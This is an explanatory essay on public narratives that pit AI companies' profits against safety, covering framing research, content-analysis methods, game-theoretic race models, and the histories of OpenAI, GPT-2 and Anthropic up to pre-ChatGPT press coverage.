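# Profit and safety in public narratives about AI development

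## What the profit-versus-safety story claims and how it is studied

Journalists, company leaders, conference speakers and critics often tell versions of the same story in public, in which the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest between making money and keeping the technology safe. "Safety" can mean anything from stopping a chatbot giving bad medical advice to preventing human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, known as existential risks. "Profit" is nearly as broad and can mean revenue, a high valuation when a company sells shares, or just staying ahead of a rival.

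On September 22, 2026, the US news site Axios published a fairly pure example of the story, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). It reported the view of industry insiders that efforts to make AI safe may be incompatible with the race for supremacy among developers and countries. The page had a blunter title for search results and link previews: "AI safety may always take a backseat to market domination".

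At least two different claims are at work here. One is about cost: safety takes money and time that investors want spent on better models. The other is about rivals: whoever slows down gets overtaken. Other tellings of the story add ideas that pull against both, so it is worth keeping four claims apart:

- The trade-off claim: making AI safer costs a developer money, speed or market share.
- The race claim: competition stops any one developer or country from slowing down alone.
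- The safety-pays claim: safety attracts customers and investors, so profit and safety point the same way.
- The marketing claim: companies' warnings about AI danger serve their commercial interests.

Mills makes the trade-off and race claims outright. Mills only hints at the safety-pays claim, by remarking that some people view open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as a safer alternative and that companies could face liability for unsafe products. Mills does not mention the marketing claim.

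### What would count as evidence

The trade-off claim is, in principle, the easiest to check. It would be supported if a company lost sales because it delayed a launch for testing, or if it gave safety research computing power that a paying product could have used. Safety work that cost nothing, or earned back what it cost, would count against the claim.

Profit and safety can conflict even when a company has no competitors. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, conducted in 2021 and 2023, about the trade-offs they saw in their work. One interviewee, Erik, described blocking a government project that his company could have taken on, which would have automated a university's scholarship decisions. He thought it was a very bad idea. Losing the work is a cost to the company whatever its rivals do, and a monopoly would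 face the same kind of choice.

The race claim holds that a developer would slow down if its rivals did. A developer that slowed down alone and lost customers, staff or funding to a faster rival would be evidence for the claim. Evidence against it would be a developer that slowed down alone and kept its place, or one that kept up its pace after its rivals had slowed down. Statements by company leaders that they would slow down if everyone else did are weak evidence, because the leaders give up nothing until somebody accepts the offer. The race claim also doesn't depend on profit. Countries compete for power as well as market share, and a state laboratory with no customers could still be in a race.

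Davood, another of the people whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed, made a strong version of the claim that safety pays. He saw no trade-off between doing things the right way and making money, because nobody would use a model they couldn't trust. One practitioner's confidence is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be buyers who switch to the product with the better safety record, or pay more for it, and investors who do the same. A developer whose sales held up after serious safety failures would be evidence against the claim.

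The safety-pays and trade-off claims can both be true of one company. Work that stops a product from embarrassing the business that bought it may well pay for itself, while precautions against harm to people who aren't customers may never do so. A company can therefore say truthfully that safety helps sales and still spend too little on it.

The marketing claim is harder to pin down because it combines a claim about effects, that warnings about AI bring in money or attention, with a claim about motives, that companies issue warnings for that reason. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues mostly for the effect. On this account, grand visions of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) keep investors interested for years because nobody can check them yet, and frightening visions work as well as hopeful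 ones. The paper also cites Worldcoin, an identity and finance venture of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, as a case of one entrepreneur offering both the problem and the solution. The argument is suggestive, but it rests on statements and documents from AI leaders, with no data on who invested and why.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation of the same pattern: OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush of development then made people worry. Timing could help separate the two accounts, since investment should follow warnings under the first and products under the second. Learning much about motive would require different evidence, either internal documents or warnings that predictably harmed the company.

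A sincere warning can also help a business. Anthis and colleagues describe a case in which someone says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate strictly, but the listener remembers only that superintelligence is coming. Their example is Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the longest-standing advocates of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was not trying to promote the company. Evidence that a warning helped a business therefore doesn't show whether the warning was sincere or true.

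### Frames, hype and expectations

Researchers who study how the press and the public talk about AI mostly use the concept of a frame, a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects prominent and leaves others out. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard account, in which a frame can define a problem, identify a cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is US foreign news during the Cold War, which treated a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong and American support for the other side as the remedy.

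The profit-versus-safety story fits this scheme well. The problem is unsafe AI, the cause is money or rivalry, the blame falls on companies, and the remedy is a slowdown or outside oversight. In the marketing claim, the problem is a misled public, the cause is the companies' need for investment, and the remedy is to take their warnings less seriously.

Framing can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same options as deaths (400 for certain, or a two-thirds chance of 600), 22% chose the certain option.

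What a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. Entman notes that before the Gulf War, US politicians and newspapers argued over whether to fight at once or try sanctions first, with war likely later. They hardly discussed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Even a heated argument over whether profit or safety will win can leave out other questions, such as whether private companies should be making the decision at all.

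Many studies use a cruder measure, which is whether coverage is favorable. Coverage has a benefit framing when an AI system's advantages predominate, and a cost framing when its harms and limits do. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) uses these categories for US newspapers. "Cost" here means a drawback of the technology, so an article complaining that a chatbot is clumsy and an article warning of catastrophe can both count as cost framing, even if neither mentions what safety costs a developer. Figures on cost framing are therefore only indirect evidence of how often the press tells the profit-versus-safety story.

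"Hype" also has a narrower meaning in research than in conversation, where most people use it to mean exaggeration. Vicsek and colleagues define it as very high expectations, expressed in superlatives or talk of revolution, combined with rising media attention. They reserve "massive-scale hype" for cases where the total volume of coverage is also large. The expectations need not be false under this definition. "Doomsday hype", another term they discuss, combines very high expectations of what AI will be able to do with an emphasis on catastrophe. This is close to what proponents of the marketing claim have in mind, since a warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that AI will be extremely capable.

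The sociology of expectations helps explain why people's expectations matter commercially. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) propose studying what people do now with their pictures of the future, such as raising money, coordinating work and managing uncertainty, rather than forecasting which technologies will succeed. Their case study is the transplanting of animal organs into people, a field that had to raise money long before it had a treatment to sell.

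When a founder promises a powerful technology, the promise attracts investors and talented staff, whose money and work make the technology more likely to arrive. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarizes the idea this way and adds that a promise can also attract legitimacy. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, treats promises as part of innovation and asks why pessimistic stories about AI in particular have drawn so much attention.

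Expectations have limited power. Brown and Michael point out that many expected futures never happened, and that a popular picture of the future is distinct from the events that follow. The theory makes it plausible that talk of danger could attract capital, but it doesn't show that this happened with AI, or that it mattered more than having products people wanted to buy.

### A content analysis, step by step

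Researchers use content analysis to find out how common a frame or claim is. They code a defined set of texts systematically, by hand or with software, and count the results. The study by Vicsek and colleagues is a good example.

The researchers chose *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* for their standing and reach, and studied their coverage from July 1, 2021 to June 30, 2022. The results therefore apply only to three elite newspapers in a single year, before ChatGPT was released, and coverage in other outlets may have been quite different.

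From the articles that a news database listed with AI as a main subject, they then kept those that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph, which left 208. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, searched UK newspapers for "generative AI" and its variants in the headline or opening, found 320 articles, and had 240 after removing duplicates. Filters like these keep out articles that barely concern AI, but they also exclude some that are relevant to the profit-versus-safety story, such as a report on a chipmaker's earnings that discusses AI safety in its tenth paragraph.

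Researchers next write a codebook, the list of questions that coders answer about every article, with rules for doubtful cases. Vicsek and colleagues used 40 variables, covering the costs and benefits in each article, its focus on past, present or future, and the people it quoted. They recorded whether those people were invested sources, meaning people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, who can include university researchers. Under one rule, coders counted a benefit or cost even if the article presented it as only possible, but not if the article called it unlikely.

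The Axios page shows that a codebook for the four claims would need the same kind of rules. Below, "yes" means that the text states the claim explicitly, and "unclear" means that the reader has to infer it.

| Part of the page | Trade-off | Race | Safety-pays | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | unclear | no | no | no |
| Title for search results | yes | unclear | no | no |
| One-line description (why slowing down may be impossible) | no | unclear | no | no |
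| Opening sentence | unclear | yes | no | no |
| Rest of the article | yes | yes | unclear | no |

A study of headlines alone might record no claim here, while a study of full articles would record two. Coders could also disagree about the codes. Another coder might mark the race claim in the opening sentence as unclear, because the sentence doesn't quite say that nobody can slow down alone.

This is why researchers have two or more people code the same articles independently. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) say in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that conclusions from such data should be trusted only after researchers have shown that the data are reliable. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which coders agree, but it is misleading when the category they are looking for is rare. Artstein gives an example from the labeling of scientific text,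 in which only about 200 of some 19,000 words belong to the category. Two people who picked entirely different sets of 200 words would still agree on about 98% of the text. The marketing claim could easily be this rare in news coverage.

Krippendorff's alpha, the measure that Vicsek and colleagues used, corrects for this. It compares the disagreement between coders with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

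$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which two coders, Meg and Owen, each judge ten items. Suppose the items are headlines and the coders must decide whether each contains the race claim. Meg marks two headlines and Owen marks four, with only one in common. They give the same answer on six of the ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Together they gave 14 noes and 6 yeses, and two answers drawn at random from those 20 would differ about 44% of the time. Alpha is therefore 0.095, which means their agreement is barely better than chance.

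Vicsek and colleagues trained three graduate students as coders and tested their agreement on part of the sample, with alpha generally above 0.80. Anthis and colleagues had one researcher code all their interviews, and they caution against demanding agreement scores from interpretive work. That seems reasonable for exploring how people think about AI, but much less so for claiming that some percentage of articles contains a given frame, since a different coder might have produced a different percentage.

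Even the last step, counting, takes some judgment. Entman criticizes coders who just add up positive and negative messages, because a disaster in the headline can outweigh several mild benefits further down. Vicsek and colleagues partly address this by recording which framing dominates each article, as well as which costs and benefits it mentions.

### Hand coding, topic models and language models

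Hand coding is slow, which is why the sample had only 208 articles, but a human coder can recognize a claim in almost any wording.

The simplest way to speed up the work is to count words. Graves-Sandriman read 40 articles closely, drew up lists of 235 words and phrases, and used software to search the whole sample for them. Such software can't distinguish "revolutionary" from "hardly revolutionary", so Graves-Sandriman then checked the hits, which is feasible with a few hundred articles, and removed those where the article negated or questioned the word, or used it about something else.

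Anthis and colleagues applied a topic model to 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million Twitter posts. Their method represents each word as a long list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts are close together, and then finds clusters. A researcher looks at the words nearest each cluster and chooses a label. For example, the cluster with "venture_capital", "ventures", "funds", "private_equity" and "fund" is labeled Venture Capital. Other clusters include Risks, OpenAI and Competitive Advantage.

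Word clusters have a serious limitation for studying the profit-versus-safety story. The trade-off claim is about how money and safety are related, and a cluster of words about money plus a cluster about risk doesn't show that relation. "Safety work is hurting our profits" and "safety work is driving our profits" would look much the same. Anthis and colleagues describe their clusters as building blocks that people combine into larger frames, and they used the interviews to learn how people combine them. Graves-Sandriman makes a related complaint about the wider literature, that some studies claim to have found frames but then present a list of topics.

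Coding with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is an attempt to combine the scale of software with something like human reading. The researcher gives the model the codebook and an article, asks the same questions a human coder would answer, and repeats this for every article. A capable model can tell the two sentences about profits apart. Researchers still need to check the output against people's codes on a sample, and they can use alpha for this because Krippendorff designed it to apply to measuring instruments as well as human coders.

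When a language model codes the articles, small changes to its instructions can change the codes, and a study may be impossible to repeat once a company withdraws the model. A model's codes can also be perfectly consistent across runs but biased in the same direction, and coding more articles doesn't remove that bias. When the coverage is about OpenAI or its rival Anthropic, a researcher who uses either company's model is relying on an interested party's product. Comparing models from several developers would reduce that worry, though models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

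### What the counts leave open

All these methods record that a claim appears, but they don't test whether it is true. Frequent repetition of the race claim in newspapers is not evidence that a developer who slowed down alone would lose its place. Similarly, a large share of benefit framing doesn't prove that the press is too kind to AI companies, because the benefits might be real. Showing that coverage is biased requires comparing it with an independent measure of the benefits and harms, which content analysis doesn't supply.

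The counts also don't show that anyone was persuaded. Entman says that finding a frame in a text doesn't guarantee that it influences the audience. Readers more easily notice and remember ideas that fit what they already think, so they can miss one that an article stresses throughout and remember one from an obscure paragraph. To measure a frame's influence, researchers have to study audiences directly, for example by showing different versions of a story to different people and comparing their answers.

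## Researchers and founders set the terms, 2013–2021

Researchers modeled the race claim mathematically before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each able to get there sooner by taking fewer precautions. Economists had modeled patent races since at least 1979, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. But a firm that loses a patent race mostly loses its investment, whereas a careless winner of the AI race could harm everyone.

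### How the 2013 model works

Each team has a capability, *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI. This is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses its safety effort, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

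µ determines how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point rarely decides the race, so teams have little reason to skip precautions. If they range from 0 to 0.1, skipping precautions almost always decides the race, and the teams take almost none.

Teams also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

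Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, there is no disaster and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.03, its chance of winning rises by about 0.02. A win is worth 1, so this adds about 0.02 to the team's expected payoff. The cut also creates a 0.03 chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.015. The team therefore gains overall by cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

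Both teams keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.75. At that level, one win in four ends in disaster, so a win is worth only 0.75, and a team that cut safety by another 0.03 would gain 0.015 and lose 0.015. This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 25%. If both teams had stayed at total safety, they would have been just as likely to win and much safer.

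With *n* teams, the general formula for this case is

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{e\,n}\right)$$

A third team would raise the risk in the example from 25% to 50%, and five teams would raise it to 70%. This is because a small cut in safety adds the same amount to a team's chance of winning however many rivals it has, but the drawback, a more dangerous AI if the team would have won anyway, matters less to a team with only a one-in-five chance. Enmity is just as important. If it fell from 1 to 0.5, the two-team risk would drop to zero.

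Information makes things worse, which surprised the researchers themselves. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give for the same example:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% |

A team that knows it is weak will take risks to have a chance of winning. With two teams, one with a capability of 0.5 would choose a safety level of only 0.25. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead has to lower its safety to 0.3, because otherwise the second team would benefit from cutting corners to overtake it. In both cases the most capable team still wins, so cutting corners only adds danger.

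However, extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. With a µ of 10 and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Public information can also be safer than private information when both µ and enmity are low.

Armstrong and colleagues used the model to recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favoring technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. But the model is only a mathematical thought experiment. Its percentages are not real-world estimates, and the researchers didn't observe any company.

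The model also doesn't independently support the trade-off claim, because it assumes that safety directly lowers a team's score. It shows why, under that assumption, teams that would all prefer to be careful might still take risks. In the model, a team with no rivals would always choose total safety, so it doesn't cover the kind of conflict that Erik described, in which a company gives up income by refusing a harmful project.

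Other assumptions matter too. The forum essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts from a similar two-player model, identifies unrealistic assumptions that drive the race, and builds a different model without some of them. One assumption in the 2013 model that seems unrealistic is that the winner takes everything. A real company that finishes a month behind may still have a good business, and so less reason to take risks.

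### What newer models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) put the race claim in more economic terms. In its model, firms split scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* sets out two starting assumptions, that firms believe being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe. The main result is that as more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

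The result depends on the whole industry sharing a fixed pool of resources, so that each firm's share shrinks as more firms enter. It also depends on how many firms there already are. Firms expect to gain from AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them, but above that number they expect it to do more harm than good and race anyway, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. "So, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," Dziuda told UChicago News.

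Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on risk also depends on this cutoff. More resources can lower the risk when there are few firms, because they have enough to spend on both speed and safety, but raise it in a crowded market. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

The model doesn't support the strongest version of the race claim, that it is pointless for one firm to slow down on its own. If a firm could convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone could end up better off. The difficulty is making the commitment convincing. A cautious government-run project could have a similar effect.

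Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also offer an alternative to the claim that company leaders' calls for regulation are marketing, which commentators pressed much harder in late 2026. A firm might want common rules so that it no longer has to match its rivals' risks. Such a firm would be acting in its own interest and still be telling the truth about the danger. The paper shows that this motive is coherent, but not that any particular executive has it.

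Not all theorists agree with the 2013 result about information. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarizes, two firms decide how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Knowing a rival's strength can tempt a team to gamble, as in the 2013 model, but firms that are trying to pace themselves need some way to see whether the other is doing the same. Determining which effect is larger among real developers would require empirical evidence that these models don't provide.

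### OpenAI's promises and its need for money

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company whose goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said that being free from financial obligations would let it focus better on a positive human impact. This is a mild version of the trade-off claim, covering human benefit in general as well as safety. Donors including Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

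The founders wanted OpenAI to be a leading institution by the time human-level AI came within reach, so that one of the leaders would put a good outcome for all above self-interest. They didn't mention a race, but it's hard to be a leading institution without competing with the others, and this later caused trouble.

OpenAI's 2015 announcement said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release with that wording for the Future of Life Institute, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it from OpenAI's website. By June 2026, OpenAI's own copy of the announcement read "as possible", without "safely". It isn't clear when or why OpenAI changed the wording, so the missing word is weak evidence of a change in priorities.

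By 2017 some people at OpenAI were worried about a race. Dario Amodei, who then worked mainly on safety there, told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped organizations working on AGI could learn to cooperate. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the interview and a *New Yorker* report that Amodei then hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as policy and ethics adviser. According to the report, Hedley presented executives with a plan to avert a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO.

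As Hedley remembered it, the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" If Hedley's memory is accurate, people inside OpenAI were arguing about profit versus safety well before the company had a product to sell. But Hedley was a participant in the dispute and gave this account years later, and Alexander retells it in an essay that argues for one side. Brockman may also have thought that winning was the safe option if someone less careful would otherwise win.

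In 2018 OpenAI tried to satisfy both camps with a Charter. The Charter warned that late-stage AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety work. OpenAI pledged that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

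In the terms of the 2013 model, this is a promise to merge teams, and to feel no enmity toward a rival with the right values. It is a limited promise, though. It applies only late in the race, and OpenAI would have to judge both the rival's values and its odds. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. (OpenAI's April 2026 principles leave out the promise to step aside, according to index.vn.)

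OpenAI was already citing competition between countries when it made its case in Washington. Jack Clark, then its strategy and communications director, told a congressional subcommittee in April 2018 that success on ethics, workforce issues and the measurement of AI would help keep the United States "globally competitive" (Clark, 2018). His argument was close to the safety-pays claim, applied to a country. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, presented competition as a threat to responsible development.

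In March 2019, OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power, talented people and supercomputers, and was moving most of its roughly 100 staff into a new "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the original nonprofit, whose board stayed in control. Only board members without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. All investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

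Under a cap of 100 times, someone who invested $10 million could take out $1 billion before the cap made any difference, so over most of the range of returns that investors normally care about, their incentives were the same as in any startup. The cap matters if AGI produces enormous wealth, which is the scenario OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented the cap as a safety measure too, since owners with unlimited upside might be tempted to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that $6.6 billion from investors in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless OpenAI adopted a structure without profit caps.

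In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license some of its technology instead. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised to keep "AI safety front and center" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2019).

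The press could now portray OpenAI as having abandoned its early ideals. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands...*, contrasted the founding promise with "a very different OpenAI" that had accepted Microsoft's money. That contrast is about who controls AI and only indirectly about whether AI is safe, since either a corporation or a nonprofit could build a safe system or a dangerous one. The two concerns are easy to confuse because OpenAI's founding promise covered both in the same sentence.

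The 2019 documents show that safety-minded founders believed they couldn't stay at the frontier on donations, but not that investors' money made OpenAI less careful. Showing that would require evidence of an actual decision in which caution and revenue conflicted.

### GPT-2 and the first accusation of publicity

A possible test had come a few weeks before the change of structure, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The system was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It could write several coherent paragraphs on a subject, although it needed a few tries to do it well and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, citing the risk that people would use such models to produce deceptive,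 biased or abusive language at scale.

The post is fairly restrained. It doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people often associate with the episode. The writers called the decision an experiment, said they weren't sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. They hoped to allow time to discuss what AI researchers should publish.

In *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, called some of the headlines and articles about the model "quite apocalyptic". He also pointed out that OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, so it was clearly seeking coverage.

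Critics disagreed about what OpenAI had done wrong. Some thought it should have released the model. The online magazine *The Gradient* published an essay on each side, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), from the research and teaching group fast.ai, made a case for release without claiming to settle the question. EFF, a digital rights group, objected more to how OpenAI had communicated, and warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

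Others questioned OpenAI's motive for withholding the model, making an early form of the marketing claim. In Lowe's account, OpenAI knew that reporters would write more about its research if they could present it as dangerous, so it withheld the model to get alarming stories, which would make the organization better known and its safety work look more valuable. Lowe added that OpenAI had a financial motive, since publicity probably brings a nonprofit more donations.

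Lowe acknowledged that outsiders couldn't rule out that OpenAI mainly wanted influence and money. Lowe believed its stated reasons, partly from knowing many of the people involved. Those connections gave Lowe relevant information, but they are also a reason for readers to discount the judgment. Lowe's better argument was that the motive didn't settle the issue, because a program that could write unlimited human-quality text would make disinformation cheaper to produce whether or not OpenAI welcomed the publicity.

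GPT-2 is a poor test of most of the claims. OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers by withholding the model, but it had no product and so lost no sales, which makes the episode weak evidence about trade-offs with profit. The timing is also weak evidence for the marketing claim. OpenAI announced its new investors 25 days after GPT-2, and it announced the Microsoft deal in July. This sequence fits the idea that alarm attracts capital, but the GPT-2 post contained both the warning and a striking demonstration of the model's abilities, and investors could have responded to either. Some investor talks had probably begun before GPT-2 appeared.

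The episode was relevant to the race claim in one respect. In May 2019 OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest version had 1.5 billion. It did so partly because many others could already train something similar. Holding a model back does less good once rivals can build their own, so even a cautious developer's decisions come to depend on what its rivals can do. OpenAI released the full model that November.

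GPT-2 did not become known for the flood of disinformation that people had feared. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) observed that by 2024 anyone could train a comparable model for about $20, and much larger ones were openly available. Willison quotes Clark comparing the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. People kept arguing about the decision. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 post, accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about the launch, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

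### Anthropic and the race to the top

Clark, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later moved to Anthropic. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020, with Daniela and a small group of senior colleagues, after disagreements over what they regarded as a lax approach to safety, according to *Is any AI safe from your boycott?*, an article in the British student newspaper Felix. They started Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to pursue a stated public mission as well as profit. The article adds that legal experts doubt whether anyone can really enforce the duty to pursue that mission.

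The argument for entering a race one considers dangerous is roughly as follows. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not the most worried researchers take part, and if they stay out, the people who worry least will lead. Researchers also need access to the most capable models to learn how such models go wrong, and only an organization with investors or customers can afford those models. OpenAI had already made parts of this argument in its Charter and in its explanation of the capped-profit company.

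Anthropic's leaders came to use the term "race to the top" for an idea that adds a further step. If one company adopts a good safety practice, and customers, job applicants or governments reward it, its rivals will have to match the practice or look careless. Competition would then spread precautions instead of weakening them.

That step requires the safety-pays claim to be at least partly true. In the 2013 model every precaution lowers a team's score, so no team would copy a safer rival. A race to the top can happen only if some precautions raise the score. Precautions that customers notice are more likely to do that than work to prevent catastrophes, because customers can't easily observe that work.

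Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, rivals slow down in response to a convincing commitment, even if no customer cares. But a company that says it must stay at the frontier has trouble convincing anyone that it will hold back.

The main objection to founding Anthropic is that a new competitor makes the race worse, however good its intentions. In the two-team example from 2013, adding a third team doubled the chance of disaster. That comparison is a bit unfair to Anthropic, because the model treats all teams as alike and so can't represent a more careful newcomer. Still, even a careful newcomer can attract money, talent and attention to the field and make existing companies hurry.

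Critics have made the same complaint about OpenAI. Scott Alexander's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* describes their view that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they use up the time left for safety research before dangerous systems arrive. A commenter on Akash's post about that essay, on an effective altruism forum, went further, saying that the AI safety community had "created the AGI race". The commenter argued that the front-runners were all companies founded in the name of safety and that ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into AI from people who would otherwise have ignored it. Amodei's record is also relevant, because he helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and its much larger successor, GPT-3.

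Defenders reply that somebody would have scaled up language models anyway, and that if this had happened later, with cheaper computing power and leaders who cared less about the risks, progress might then have been faster and more dangerous. Neither side can test what would have happened. Settling the matter would require knowing how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because Anthropic is competing, and how many precautions its rivals have taken only because Anthropic took them first.

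## Press coverage before ChatGPT, 2009–2022

Newspapers covered AI mostly as business news, and for a long time they hardly covered it at all. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found just over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Coverage began rising sharply in late 2009. The researchers paid people online to judge how optimistic each paragraph was about AI, with three readers per paragraph. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

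The readers also marked particular hopes and fears, including the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI. The share of AI articles expressing this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the later years, but it was still rare, with 231 mentions in 30 years. That count may be too high, because Fast and Horvitz included a mention if one of the three readers saw it. When they checked this rule on a different fear, about military uses of AI, roughly one in five of the flagged paragraphs didn't express that fear.

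### AI as a product

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, studied eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements or initiatives from industry, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). The products included smartphones, running shoes and sex robots. Journalists often presented AI as a competent answer to public problems such as cancer and rarely asked whether something else would work better.

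*Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) reports that a third of unique sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share from universities and six times the share from government. The Oxford Martin School describes the figure as a third of articles, but the two measures can differ because a few executives whom journalists quote repeatedly could appear in far more than a third of articles.

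About one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. Musk had publicly called AI an existential threat by then, but he was also a regular subject of business news, so this figure doesn't measure how many of the articles were about danger.

Coverage like this leaves little room for describing a conflict between profit and safety. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen concluded that it treated AI mainly as a private commercial concern and undercut the role of public action. The two sides of the conflict also tended to appear in different outlets. Right-leaning outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasized ethics and discrimination.

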